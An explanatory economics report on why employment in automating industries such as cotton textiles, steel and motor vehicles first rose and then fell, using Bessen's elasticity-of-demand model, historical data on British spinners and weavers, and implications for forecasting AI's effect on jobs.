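# Industries where automation first raised and later cut employment, and what they imply for forecasts of AI and jobs

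## How automation can raise employment and later reduce it

In several industries that automated heavily, employment rose for decades and then fell, while output per worker grew the whole time. American cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles all followed this path, which forms an inverted U when employment is plotted over time. Some economists who forecast the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on jobs study these industries because their workforces grew for decades alongside labor-saving machines before shrinking.

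The later fall in employment is better known than the earlier rise. In 1958, the US broadwoven cloth industry employed more than 300,000 production workers and the primary steel industry more than 500,000, according to James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). By 2011, those numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000. Imports explain part of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

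Machines had been saving labor in the cotton mills for more than a century before 1958, though, and for much of that time mill owners kept hiring. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed about three times as many workers at the end as at the start, leaving aside imports and exports. The speed of automation does not explain the later fall in employment. According to Bessen, output per worker in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising in the nineteenth century and when it was falling in the late twentieth. His explanation is that buyers at first responded to cheaper cloth by buying much more of it, but eventually stopped doing so.

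### Jobs, productivity and elasticity

Industry employment is the number of people who work for the producers of a good or service, whatever their job. Occupational employment is the number of people who do one kind of work, across all employers. A bookkeeper at a steelworks is counted in both steel industry employment and bookkeeping employment, and one can rise while the other falls.

Labor productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes official US figures, divides real output by hours worked. As BLS explains, this ratio does not isolate what workers contribute. New machinery, better management, fuller use of a factory's capacity and services bought from other firms can all change it. A rise in labor productivity therefore does not prove that automation occurred, although when a mill replaces hand looms with power looms, automation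 accounts for most of the gain.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a one percent price cut brings two percent more sales, the elasticity is 2. Economists call demand elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. Many papers report price elasticities as negative numbers because price and quantity move in opposite directions, but the minus sign is omitted here. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when buyers' incomes rise by one percent.

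### From productivity to employment

Employment equals output divided by output per worker, so if output per worker doubles, employment grows only if output more than doubles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly the same condition, saying that higher productivity can raise employment or wages if demand for the output grows at least as much. Imas gives an example in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* in which ten workers each make one calculator a day, until a new tool lets each of them make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs. For all ten workers to keep their jobs, customers would have to buy a hundred a day.

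Customers might take a hundred if the price fell far enough, and Bessen's model is about that link. Write w for the wage, A for the number of units one worker makes, and L for employment. Suppose that wages are the only cost and that competition forces the price down to cost. A worker who earns w makes A units, so each unit sells for

p = w/A

At that price buyers purchase some quantity, D(p). Producers make exactly that much, and every unit takes 1/A of a worker, which gives

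L = D(p)/A

Now raise productivity by one percent and leave the wage alone. The price falls by one percent. Buyers respond by purchasing ε percent more, where ε is the price elasticity. Meanwhile each unit takes one percent less labor than before. For small changes the two effects simply add:

percentage change in employment = ε − 1

A one percent gain in productivity raises employment by one percent when the elasticity of demand is 2 and lowers it by half a percent when the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is 1, employment doesn't change because the extra sales offset the labor saved.

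The same two equations also imply that total spending on the product equals total wages in the industry, or pD(p) = wL, because wages are the only cost. If the wage is steady, employment rises and falls with total spending. When cloth gets cheaper, employment in the industry therefore rises only if people spend more on cloth in total.

Faster productivity growth makes employment change faster, but the elasticity of demand determines whether employment rises or falls. If the elasticity is 2, productivity growth of 5 percent a year creates jobs five times as fast as growth of 1 percent. Bessen uses this to argue that rapid improvement in AI need not destroy jobs. The argument holds only while demand stays elastic, and rapid progress also brings that period to an end sooner.

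The threshold of 1 depends less on these simplifications than one might expect. *Contradictory effects of technological change across developed countries* (Blien, Ludewig and Rossen, 2023) derives the same condition in a model where firms set prices by adding a fixed percentage to their wage costs, and again in one where firms use capital as well as labor. If wages also rise as unemployment falls, productivity has a weaker effect on employment because part of the gain goes into pay, but the turning point stays at an elasticity of 1.

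It matters whether the elasticity in the formula is that of a single firm or of the whole industry. A single firm in a competitive market can win customers from its rivals by charging slightly less, so demand for its product is extremely elastic and, as Blien and colleagues note, the condition for job growth always holds for it. The industry as a whole has no such rivals. A firm can therefore automate and grow while its industry shrinks, which may partly explain why research on robots looks inconsistent. Bessen cites one study in which firms that adopted robots increased their employment, two that found no effect, and one that found a negative effect.

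### Why elasticity falls as the price falls

The elasticity has so far been taken as given. The formula produces an inverted U in employment only if the elasticity starts above 1 and later falls below it, so Bessen has to explain why that would happen in more than one industry.

Bessen draws on the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people value the same good differently depending on what they use it for. When stone gets cheaper, the people who already build with it benefit, and others begin to use it to pave roads or in place of brick or wood. Bessen applies this to cloth. A person will pay a high price for the cloth for her first set of clothes, but she buys cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. The values she places on all the possible uses form a distribution, and at any price she buys cloth for every use that is worth more to her than the price. Demand is the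 part of the distribution that lies above the price. Bessen scales demand so that 1 means every want for cloth is met.

In this picture the elasticity is

ε = p × g(p) / D(p)

where g(p) measures how much cloth goes to uses worth almost exactly the current price. Those are the uses that a small price cut brings in. When the price is high, D(p) is small, because buyers are purchasing for very few uses, so even a modest number of new uses is a large percentage increase. A one percent cut is also a large step in money terms when the price is high, and takes in a wide band of values. As the price comes down, both advantages shrink. Buyers already have most of what they want, and one percent of a low price is hardly anything. Bessen illustrates the two ends with wardrobes. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, and much of the cloth was slow work done at home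 on the farm. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets and used textiles for upholstery and draperies too, and further price cuts brought in little new demand. Economists call this condition satiation.

Bessen proves two propositions about the model. The first applies to any distribution of values with a single peak, meaning one most common value with fewer uses on either side. At prices below that peak, elasticity never rises as the price falls. This does not guarantee an inverted U, because elasticity could fall from 5 to 3 and never reach 1. The second proposition is that if the values follow a normal, lognormal, exponential or uniform distribution, demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it. An industry whose price starts above that level and ends below it will first gain and then lose jobs as productivity grows.

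The inverted U in Bessen's model depends on the choice of distribution. Economists and operations researchers use the same ratio to find the price that brings a seller the most revenue. Lariviere (2006), in *A Note on Probability Distributions with Increasing Generalized Failure Rates*, points out that if the ratio rises steadily with price, it can equal 1 at only one price, which in Bessen's setting means only one employment peak. The lognormal distribution meets this condition. Lariviere also describes the Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high values and for which the ratio is the same at every price. With a Pareto distribution, elasticity in Bessen's model is constant and the inverted U disappears. Jobs grow for as long as the price stays within the range of values if the elasticity is above 1, and shrink from the beginning if it is below 1.

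The model can produce an inverted U but doesn't have to. Bessen assumes a lognormal distribution for cotton, steel and motor vehicles and gets a close fit, with elasticities that start well above 1 and end near zero. He cautions that the markets where AI is used may not have similar distributions.

In his model, a buyer weighs the price of cloth against the value of her time, so a raise has much the same effect on demand as a price cut. The income elasticity is a fixed multiple of the price elasticity, and the two decline together. This is convenient for the theory, but it makes it hard to tell from the data whether higher incomes or lower prices raised demand.

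### A worked example

The algebra is simplest for the exponential distribution, where demand is D = exp(−p) and its elasticity equals the price, p. In this example, the wage is 4 and productivity doubles at each step.

| Productivity (A) | Price (4/A) | Elasticity | Quantity bought | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.092 |
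| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.076 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.779 | 0.049 |

The first doubling of productivity cuts the price from 4 to 2, and buyers purchase more than seven times as much. Each unit takes half the labor, so employment rises by a factor of about 3.7. The last doubling also halves the price, but buyers purchase only 28 percent more, and employment drops by about 36 percent. The technology improves in the same way in both steps, so the difference in employment comes from how strongly demand responds to the lower price. Employment peaks where the elasticity of demand equals 1.

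At that peak, the quantity bought is 0.368, so buyers have met little more than a third of their possible wants when employment starts to fall. With a uniform distribution, the figure would be one half. In the model, jobs start to disappear well before everyone has enough, which is when the word "satiation" suggests they would. Sales are still growing briskly at that stage, so an industry can be past its employment peak without looking saturated.

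The last row still has more than twice as many workers as the first, so someone who compared only those two rows would conclude that sixteenfold productivity growth raised employment. If they started at the peak instead, they would conclude that productivity growth reduced it.

### When wages are only part of the cost

The formula ε − 1 assumes that wages are the only cost of the product and that buyers receive the whole saving, but neither is true of most products. The version below is this report's extension, not one of Bessen's results, and adds only one step to the same arithmetic.

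Let s be labor's share of cost: the part of a unit's cost that pays the workers whose tasks are being automated. Let the other costs per unit stay fixed. A one percent rise in these workers' productivity then lowers the cost of a unit by only s percent. Let f be the pass-through, the fraction of the saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. If the price starts out equal to cost, it falls by f × s percent, and buyers purchase f × s × ε percent more. Each unit still takes one percent less labor, so for each one percent of productivity growth

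percentage change in employment = f × s × ε − 1

When s = 1 and f = 1, this reduces to Bessen's formula. If wages are half of cost and firms pass the whole saving on to customers through lower prices, the price elasticity of demand must exceed 2 for jobs to grow. If firms instead keep half the saving as profit, it must exceed 4.

St John (2025), in *Factor Price Elasticity of Demand*, follows Alfred Marshall's much older analysis of the related question of how demand for an input responds to its own price. In Marshall's analysis, as here, the answer depends on the input's share of total cost and the price elasticity of the final product. Marshall's answer also depends on how easily producers can substitute one input for another, which the extension leaves out. If an occupation's work becomes cheaper and employers respond by using more of it in each unit of output, employment will be higher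 than the formula implies.

Blien and colleagues get a threshold of 1 even with capital in the model because the other costs fall too in their versions. Either those costs remain a fixed multiple of the wage cost, or the new technology saves capital and labor in the same proportion. The extension instead assumes a technology that saves only labor. Real cases probably lie somewhere between, and the saving is smaller still if the machine itself is expensive.

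The cost share s matters most for occupations, because few of them sell their work as a separate product. A bank teller's time is one component of what a bank offers. If tellers account for a tenth of the cost, the elasticity of demand for the bank's services would have to exceed 10 for lower prices alone to increase teller employment. An elasticity that high is implausible for almost any product, so when an occupation with a small cost share grows after automation, the cause is likely to be something other than a cheaper final product.

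The extension also shows that employment can follow an inverted U without a falling elasticity of demand. If the elasticity stays at 2 (the Pareto case, with D = 1/p²), the wage stays at 4, and other costs stay at 1 per unit, then as productivity goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, employment goes from 0.040 to 0.056, 0.063, 0.056 and 0.040. Buyers respond to price in the same way throughout, but wages shrink from 80 percent of the cost to 20 percent, so further savings on wages barely lower the price. Employment peaks when labor's share reaches one half. This is an alternative to satiation as an explanation of the historical curves, and the shape of an employment graph cannot distinguish between them.

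### Demand that shifts for other reasons

People also purchase more of a product for reasons that have nothing to do with its price. The population grows, incomes rise, a new use turns up, a regulation changes. Such a change is a demand shift, and it needs a term of its own. If productivity grows by a percent a year and demand shifts by d percent a year, then approximately

percentage change in employment = a × (f × s × ε − 1) + d

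Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year, wages are the industry's only cost, all savings are passed on to buyers, and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5. Falling prices then raise demand by too little to offset the productivity gain, and the industry loses 1.5 percent of its jobs each year. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year and the income elasticity is 1, the resulting shift in demand adds 2 percent, so employment rises by half a percent a year even though demand is price-inelastic. If income growth later slows to 1 percent, employment falls by half a percent a year. Employment therefore peaks without any change in how buyers respond to price. Rising employment during automation is weak evidence of elastic demand unless someone has separated the shift in demand from the response to price.

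Technology can itself shift demand. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, argues that automation improves quality and makes new products possible as well as lowering prices. A lower price leads buyers to take up more of the existing uses, while a new product adds uses. Bessen calls demand "elastic" enough when these effects together raise output enough for jobs to grow. That is a fair summary of whether jobs will grow, but it is not a price elasticity, so an estimate of one cannot be used for the other.

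Cheaper substitutes and imports can also reduce an industry's employment. Bessen's demand model assumes either that the product has no close substitutes or that their prices hardly change, so it doesn't account for buyers who switch when a rival material gets much cheaper. With imports, a country's consumption of a product can differ from its production. When Bessen predicts employment rather than consumption, he adjusts for imports, population and hours worked.

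Blien and colleagues tested an equation with both a price response and an income term on manufacturing, construction and mining in nine developed countries, using data from as early as 1970 up to 2015. They found inelastic demand in every industry group. The average price elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, and the average income elasticity was between 1.0 and 1.3. Productivity growth reduced employment, as theory predicts when demand is inelastic, but by much less than predicted. At an elasticity of 0.2, the simple formula implies that a one percent productivity gain removes 0.8 percent of jobs, but they estimated about 0.14 percent. Errors in the estimated elasticities could explain some of that gap. They also think their broad industry groups may hide smaller branches with elastic demand. They left out services, which include most of the occupations in the current debate about AI, because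 the data were too unreliable.

### Full automation

All of these formulas assume partial automation, in which machines do some of the work but each additional unit of output still requires human labor. The equation L = D(p)/A includes this assumption because each unit takes 1/A of a worker. Under full automation, additional output requires no labor from the occupation, so growth in demand creates no jobs in it, regardless of the elasticity.

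Employment can first rise and then fall on the way to that limit. In the first row of the table, productivity is 1 and employment is 0.018. If machines take over 90 percent of the labor in each unit, productivity rises to 10 and employment nearly quadruples, to 0.067, because the much lower price increases demand so much. If they take over 99 percent, productivity rises to 100 and employment falls to about 0.010, roughly half its starting level. At 100 percent, employment is zero. The share of the work that machines can do is therefore of little use for predicting employment unless one also knows the demand and what work remains for people.

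Imas adds a reason why the last step might come abruptly. Automating one task out of twenty still leaves the employer paying a worker to do the other nineteen, but automating the only remaining task saves the entire wage, so firms will invest more to automate the last task than the first. Jobs with one or two core tasks are more exposed to this than jobs with many.

Full automation has been rare. Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. Others vanished because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a different technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. In a 2019 chapter, he expected AI to automate mostly parts of occupations for another ten or twenty years, because the AI of the time failed badly at many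 human tasks. That judgment may not hold for the systems of 2026. In his later report on software, he still thinks developers are needed for the near future to design products and to check that the code does what the design requires. He writes that their numbers could stop growing if demand for software is satiated or if software no longer needs anyone to work on it. Employment would fall in either case, but after satiation a new use for software could start the hiring again.

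## Cotton textiles

American mills began weaving on power looms in 1814. The power loom automated only part of a weaver's job, so mills still needed weavers to make more cloth. The industry kept adding workers for about a century before it began to shrink.

### The power loom and the weaver's job

Weaving means passing a crosswise thread, the weft, over and under many lengthwise threads, the warp. A hand weaver did this by sending a shuttle back and forth across the loom. According to Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, a good weaver made 100 passes a minute, but he wove for only about 65 percent of his working time. He spent the rest setting up the loom and mending broken threads, so he averaged 65 passes a minute over the whole day.

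The power loom moved the shuttle by machinery. The first commercially successful model, which William Horrocks patented in England in 1803, averaged only 35 passes a minute. According to Allen, it could still compete because a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and staff it with women, who earned less than hand weavers. The loom also depended on the dressing machine, which coated the warp with flour before the warp went onto the loom. Hand weavers had lost a lot of weaving time to this job. Once a machine did it in advance, one weaver with an assistant could run two power looms.

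Looms then got faster, and by 1860 British ones averaged 200 passes a minute. Weavers still had to refill shuttles, mend broken threads and watch for faults, but each tended more looms at once. Bessen found in *More/Better Machines* that an American weaver in 1902 ran seven or eight looms and made over 25 times as much cloth an hour as a weaver making comparable cloth a century earlier. That fits Allen's speeds, since eight looms at 200 passes a minute do the work of about 25 hand weavers. Bessen credits much of the labor saving to skills weavers acquired, not to inventions. From the 1890s the Northrop loom also replaced empty bobbins automatically, which let each weaver run even more looms.

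Few of the new American mill workers were craftsmen who had worked hand looms. According to Atack, owners commonly hired either large numbers of single, native-born women (the Lowell system) or whole families and more immigrants (the Rhode Island system).

### The rise and fall of mill employment

The table combines estimates of cotton mill workers with census population figures. From 1950 the count also covers mills that wove synthetic fibers.

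| Year | Production workers | US population | Workers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 12,000 | 9.6 million | 1.2 |
| 1830 | 55,000 | 12.9 million | 4.3 |
| 1860 | 122,000 | 31.4 million | 3.9 |
| 1900 | 303,000 | 76.2 million | 4.0 |
| 1920 | 450,000 | 106 million | 4.2 |
| 1950 | 350,000 | 151 million | 2.3 |
| 1995 | 120,000 | 266 million | 0.5 |
| 2011 | 16,000 | 312 million | 0.05 |

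Employment peaked at about 450,000 around 1920.

The last column, mill jobs per inhabitant, follows a different pattern from the others. It more than tripled in the 1820s and then stayed close to four per thousand for ninety years, because mill employment grew about as fast as the population. If buyers' response to cheaper cloth explains the rise in cotton employment, most of that effect must have come before 1830.

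*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) separates technology from other causes of the fall in employment. Bessen uses his demand model to predict how many workers the industry would have needed if productivity had grown as it did and imports had played no part. The prediction accounts for 238,000 of the 334,000 jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 (71 percent), but only 36,000 of the 104,000 lost after 1995 (35 percent).

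Imported clothing probably explains most of the rest. Cloth imports were only 8.9 percent in 2005, but when an American buys a shirt sewn abroad from foreign cloth, an American weaver loses a sale and the statistics don't count the cloth as an import. Bessen ends his demand estimates in 1995 because after that date his measure of consumption misses too much of the cloth that Americans wore. The unexplained 65 percent also includes the effects of the recession and any change in taste, so it is an upper limit on the effect of trade.

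### Bessen's estimates of demand

In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen fits a lognormal demand curve to 52 observations of cotton cloth consumed per person between 1820 and 1995, using output per hour as a proxy for price. He calculates yards per person for each year by adding net imports to domestic production and dividing by population, and he includes an estimate of cotton cloth woven at home in the early years. The curve has an R-squared of 0.993 and implies a demand elasticity of 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995.

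Bessen's 1810 figure is an extrapolation, because the data begin in 1820. It isn't far from the economic historian Robert Zevin's earlier guess of about 2.5 for the start of the period, but it is much less certain than the close fit suggests.

Output per hour can stand in for price only if mills passed their savings on to buyers. To test this, Bessen divided the wage by the wholesale price of cotton sheeting and compared the result with output per hour. If mills passed on all their savings and labor's share of cost was stable, the two should rise in proportion. Their correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that savings reached buyers in the long run, as one would expect with so many competing mills. It is weaker evidence about any particular decade, because two series that both rise for 150 years will correlate strongly even if prices lag behind costs for long stretches.

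The date at which elasticity fell to 1 matters more for employment than the values at either end. Bessen doesn't report this date, but his published coefficients imply it. In his main estimate, elasticity falls to 1 when Americans buy about 32 yards of cloth each per year, roughly a quarter of the 133 yards at which the curve levels off. At his growth rates, that happened around 1860, give or take a decade or so. When he fits the curve to actual prices relative to wages, elasticity falls to 1 at about 10 yards per person, which puts the date around 1830. The price-based estimate is less precise, but it agrees better with the flat stretch in jobs per inhabitant.

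Demand for cotton textiles had become inelastic at least half a century before employment peaked. The population more than tripled between 1860 and 1920, which raised demand and kept total employment rising after price cuts had stopped adding jobs. The date when an industry's employment peaks therefore doesn't show when buyers stopped responding strongly to price.

### How much of the growth price can explain

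The hundredfold rise in cloth consumption that Bessen reports for the nineteenth century is almost certainly per person, although he doesn't specify. If it were a total, mill employment could only have roughly tripled, but it grew 25-fold between 1820 and 1900 alone. His fitted curve also implies consumption of about one yard per person in 1810 and 70 to 80 yards in 1900. The threefold rise in labor needs that the hundredfold figure implies is therefore also per person. Because the population was fourteen times as large in 1900 as in 1800, the total number of workers would have grown more than fortyfold.

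Bessen gives a thirtyfold rise in output per worker, but his growth rate of 3 percent a year from 1820 to 1900 compounds to only about elevenfold. Reaching thirtyfold would require output per worker to have nearly tripled between 1800 and 1820. That is plausible, since machines began to replace hand spinning and hand weaving in those years, but his series doesn't cover them.

From 1820 to the peak in 1920, mill employment grew about 37-fold, and population growth accounts for a factor of 11.

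Part of the increase also came from work moving from homes to mills. Bessen estimates that American households wove 9.6 million yards of cotton cloth in 1820, using the equivalent of 5,600 full-time workers. By 1830 they wove very little. Adding those 5,600 to the 12,000 people in the mills raises the starting workforce by a factor of about 1.5, which is the part of the increase that this shift explains.

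That leaves a factor of about 2.3 for everything else, including the response to price. If we take logarithms so that the contributions add up, population accounts for about two thirds of the growth in mill jobs, the end of home weaving for a tenth, and everything else for a little under a quarter.

Several other changes could help explain that quarter. One is that American cloth replaced British cloth. *Path Dependence and the Origins of Cotton Textile Manufacturing in New England* (Rosenbloom 2002) traces the American industry to the Embargo Act of 1807 and the War of 1812, which kept British goods out. British imports resumed in 1815, and American manufacturers then sought protection. In 1820 they had been competing with those imports for only a few years, so some of the fourfold growth in mill jobs over the next decade probably came from winning back customers who had been buying British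 cloth. Working weeks also got shorter, so mills needed more people for the same hours of labor.

Of the possible explanations, rising income could account for the most. Bessen's figures imply that GDP per person rose by about three quarters between 1810 and 1860 and roughly doubled again by 1900. If the income elasticity of demand for cloth was about 1, higher incomes alone would have tripled the cloth each person bought between 1820 and 1900. That is more than the remaining factor of 2.3, so the response to price may have added no jobs on balance after 1820.

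Price still mattered. Output per worker rose about elevenfold over those eighty years, and if people had bought only the extra cloth that higher incomes led them to buy, the mills would have needed far fewer workers per inhabitant. Cheaper cloth made up most of the difference. The response to price roughly offset the labor that machines saved, and population growth raised total employment. The calculation is rough, partly because higher incomes also meant higher mill wages, which slowed the fall in cloth prices.

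Zevin reached a similar view of the early boom, when demand grew by as much as 8 or 9 percent a year. He attributed the growth mainly to the rising population of the West, but also to higher incomes, growing cities, costly substitutes and cheaper transport. Bessen accepts that the West mattered, especially before 1820, but argues that highly elastic demand made the boom larger and that the boom faded because demand became less elastic.

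Bessen's estimate of household production covers only cotton, although most wool and linen was also made at home. When a family replaced homespun linen with mill cotton, the purchase therefore appears in the data as growth in demand for cotton. This could be seen as a one-time move from home to market or as a response to price, since cheap cotton was a good reason to stop spinning. Bessen takes the second view, but the data can't fully settle the question.

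### Hand spinners

The American mill figures start with the first factories, so they leave out the people who did the work before then. Historians have counted such workers in Britain, and when they are included, the effect of the same machines on employment looks very different.

Before the Industrial Revolution, women spun most yarn at home on spinning wheels. Supplying one handloom weaver could take as many as ten spinners, according to Burnette. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, worked as hand spinners around 1770. Nearly all were women, and some were children. Output per worker in spinning rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Machines replaced hand spinning first in cotton, then in wool and flax, and by the 1830s it had almost disappeared.

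Factories re-employed few of these women. In the 1851 census, the factory jobs directly created by the new machines employed less than 1 percent of the population, or at most about 210,000 people, and more than half of them were men and boys. Demand for yarn grew enormously, but not nearly enough to offset a hundredfold rise in productivity. A graph of British textile employment that began with the factories would show a long rise and miss the initial collapse that would appear if it began in 1770 and included spinners.

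No one collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider relies on more than 200 written sources. The most important for the later period is an 1834 survey by a government commission on poor relief. Of 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. Other things, such as farm conditions, may also have reduced women's work, and officials answering a survey about poverty had some reason to stress it. Schneider's comparison of places that appear in both the 1834 replies and Arthur Young's travel surveys of around 1770 is more convincing. More than 40 percent of these places had spinning around 1770, and none reported it in 1834. Only one place reported little or irregular work for women in the earlier surveys, but half did in 1834.

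Many women did farm work and spun in seasons when farms weren't hiring. When spinning work disappeared, many of them were therefore underemployed for part of the year rather than wholly without work.

### Handloom weavers

Cheap machine-spun yarn at first created jobs for hand weavers, because only they could turn it into cloth until the power loom became practical. Allen puts their number at close to a quarter of a million at the peak, around 1810 to 1820. In the best years they earned two or three times as much as a laborer.

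Allen argues that these high earnings helped bring about the power loom. He calculates the profit from a weaving mill with looms of different speeds, at the prices of 1800 to 1814. With a dressing machine, a loom would have had to average 38 passes a minute to earn investors a 15 percent return. Horrocks's loom averaged close to that, at 35, when mills began to use it. If hand weavers had earned only a laborer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper, and a loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to earn the same return. Inventors would then have had to pay for years of further development before they had anything to sell.

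Evidence from Ulster's linen industry supports him. Weavers there worked for very low wages, and manufacturers kept them on hand looms through the 1840s, although a cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen. After the Famine reduced the population and wages rose, the mills switched to power looms.

In the British cotton industry, earnings fell well before the number of weavers did. By 1820 handloom weavers earned 25 percent less than factory workers, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work*, and their real wages fell to about a quarter of their peak and kept falling. Hundreds of thousands stayed in the trade anyway. Some refused factory work because of the conditions and the loss of independence. Many had no other work to go to, because cotton factories grew too slowly in the first two decades of the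 century to absorb them and machines had already taken over spinning. Britain still had twice as many handloom weavers as factory workers in 1820 (MIT Stone Center 2026), so the number of weavers at that date did not reflect most of the damage done by the power loom.

Most power-loom workers were not former hand weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how a smaller number of lower-paid power-loom workers replaced several hundred thousand skilled artisans. The power-loom workers earned less than hand weavers had in their best years, but more than hand weavers were earning by the 1820s.

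Handloom weaving thus followed its own inverted U. The number of weavers rose because spinning machines made their yarn much cheaper, then fell because power looms took over their work. Satiated demand did not cause the decline, since people were still buying more cloth every year.

### Why an industry can grow while an occupation disappears

Suppose 100 hand weavers make all the cloth in a town. A mill opens where each worker makes four times as much cloth as a hand weaver, and the lower price raises sales fivefold. The mill now makes all the cloth and needs 125 workers. Textile employment in the town has grown by a quarter, even though all the hand-weaving jobs are gone.

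Cotton textiles meet the condition that elasticity must exceed 1, but that condition applies to the industry as a whole. Hand weavers could keep their jobs only if people still wanted cloth made by hand. The power loom fully automated hand weaving but only partly automated the industry, which still needed people to run the looms. Strong demand for cloth may even have hurt hand weavers, since it gave mill owners a reason to build more power looms.

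A growing industry does not necessarily hire the people whose occupation is shrinking. In Britain, hand spinners had lived all over the country, but the new jobs were in factory districts, and mill owners could choose younger and cheaper workers.

Job losses can also fall on people who would have entered a trade later, rather than on those already in it. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study of English bootmaking that uses more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. As the trade mechanized, 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared, so total employment hardly changed. Few established bootmakers lost their jobs. The artisan trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

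## Steel and motor vehicles

Households buy cloth directly but rarely buy steel. Railroads, builders and carmakers buy it, and households pay for it through the price of train tickets, apartments and cars. American steel employment still followed an inverted U, with more than 500,000 production workers in 1958 and about 100,000 in 2011. Motor vehicle employment followed a similar curve but peaked decades later.

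### Demand for a material

Steel is an intermediate good, which firms use to make other things. Its price is usually a small part of what the final buyer pays. Suppose steel accounts for 10 percent of the cost of a car. If steel gets 10 percent cheaper and carmakers pass on the saving, a car gets 1 percent cheaper. If the price elasticity of demand for cars is 2, carmakers then sell 2 percent more cars and buy 2 percent more steel. The elasticity of demand for steel is therefore only 0.2, even though demand for cars is elastic.

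Demand for steel can be much more elastic when steel takes customers from another material. Early steel rails cost far more than iron rails but lasted much longer, so some railroads bought them. Bessen recounts that by 1883 steel rails were also cheaper, and production of iron rails ended. He reasonably counts the railroads' switch to steel as part of the response to price, but steel could replace iron only once.

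Since the 1970s, aluminum and other materials may in turn have replaced some of the steel in cars and cans. Steelmakers can lose sales this way even if people still want more of these goods.

### The growth of the mills

Bessen dates the growth of American steel consumption from the Bessemer process of 1856, which blows air through molten iron to burn off carbon. Open-hearth furnaces, which were slower but easier to control, later replaced Bessemer converters, and basic oxygen furnaces replaced open hearths. These changes saved labor on each ton but left plenty of work for furnace crews and for the crews who rolled the hot metal into rails, bars or sheets, so this was partial automation. Output per hour grew by 3 percent a year from 1860 to 1900, the same rate as in cotton, and employment grew quickly too.

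Bessen fits the same kind of demand curve to steel as to cotton, using 35 observations of raw steel consumed per person between 1860 and 1982. The elasticity of demand falls from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982. His coefficients imply that consumption levels off at 0.68 short tons per person a year, and that demand becomes inelastic at about half that amount. At his average growth rates, demand became inelastic around 1930, or a decade or two earlier if productivity grew unusually fast at the start of the century. The mills still employed 550,000 production workers in 1950. As in cotton, the large job losses came well after demand had become inelastic, and population growth helped keep employment up in the meantime.

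These estimates are uncertain despite the R-squared of 0.98. When Bessen uses prices instead of output per hour, the level at which consumption flattens out nearly doubles, to 1.32 tons, with a standard error of 0.64. He uses the price of rails as a proxy for the price of all steel, and he ignores steel imports between 1890 and 1957 for lack of data. He also has no separate measure of railroad or city building, so he in effect attributes all the growth in steel demand from that construction to cheaper steel. Cheaper steel did cause some of that growth, but probably not all of it.

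### Where the predictions fail

Bessen's model has no business cycle, so it misses the Great Depression, when actual employment dropped well below the prediction. One would expect this of steel and cars, because a railroad can put off laying new track and a family can keep its old car for another year. During the Second World War, motor vehicle factories employed more people than the model predicts, presumably because many workers were making military equipment, which a count of cars and trucks leaves out.

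The prediction error for steel after 1982 lasts longer. Bessen's data leave out the steel in imported machinery, just as they leave out the cloth in imported clothing. In the industries that make metal products and machinery, net imports rose by 10.5 percent relative to domestic production between 1982 and 1987. He therefore stops estimating demand in 1982. His curve, extended to 2011, predicts 153,000 production workers, but the mills had only 100,000.

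Steel prices also stopped following productivity between 1974 and 1982. Until 1974, output per hour and the ratio of wages to steel prices had moved together, with a correlation of 0.98. Energy and material costs then rose sharply, so steel buyers did not get the price cuts that savings on labor would otherwise have allowed.

### Demand, imports and technology in the job losses

Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013), in *Reallocation and Technology*, give the basic figures for the decline.

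| | 1960 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Steel produced (tons) | 130 million | 110 million |
| Tons per worker | 260 | 1,100 |

Lower output explains little of the job loss. If the mills had still made 130 million tons in 2000, they would have needed about 118,000 workers, so rising output per worker accounts for roughly 380,000 of the 400,000 lost jobs. Those jobs would have survived only if Americans had wanted more than four times as much steel as in 1960. Rising output per worker and flat demand therefore caused the loss together, and assigning each a separate share would be misleading.

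Demand per person fell, because total demand was flat while the population grew by more than half over those forty years. If the mills had made as much steel per American in 2000 as in 1960, they would have employed about 185,000 people. Imports account for part of the gap between that figure and actual employment. AISI's *Steel Imports Down 4 percent in December vs. November* (2026), a release from the steelmakers' trade association, reports that imports supplied 18 percent of the American market for finished steel in 2025. As a rough guide, if imports had the same share in 2000, American mills would have needed about 22,000 more workers to make that steel themselves.

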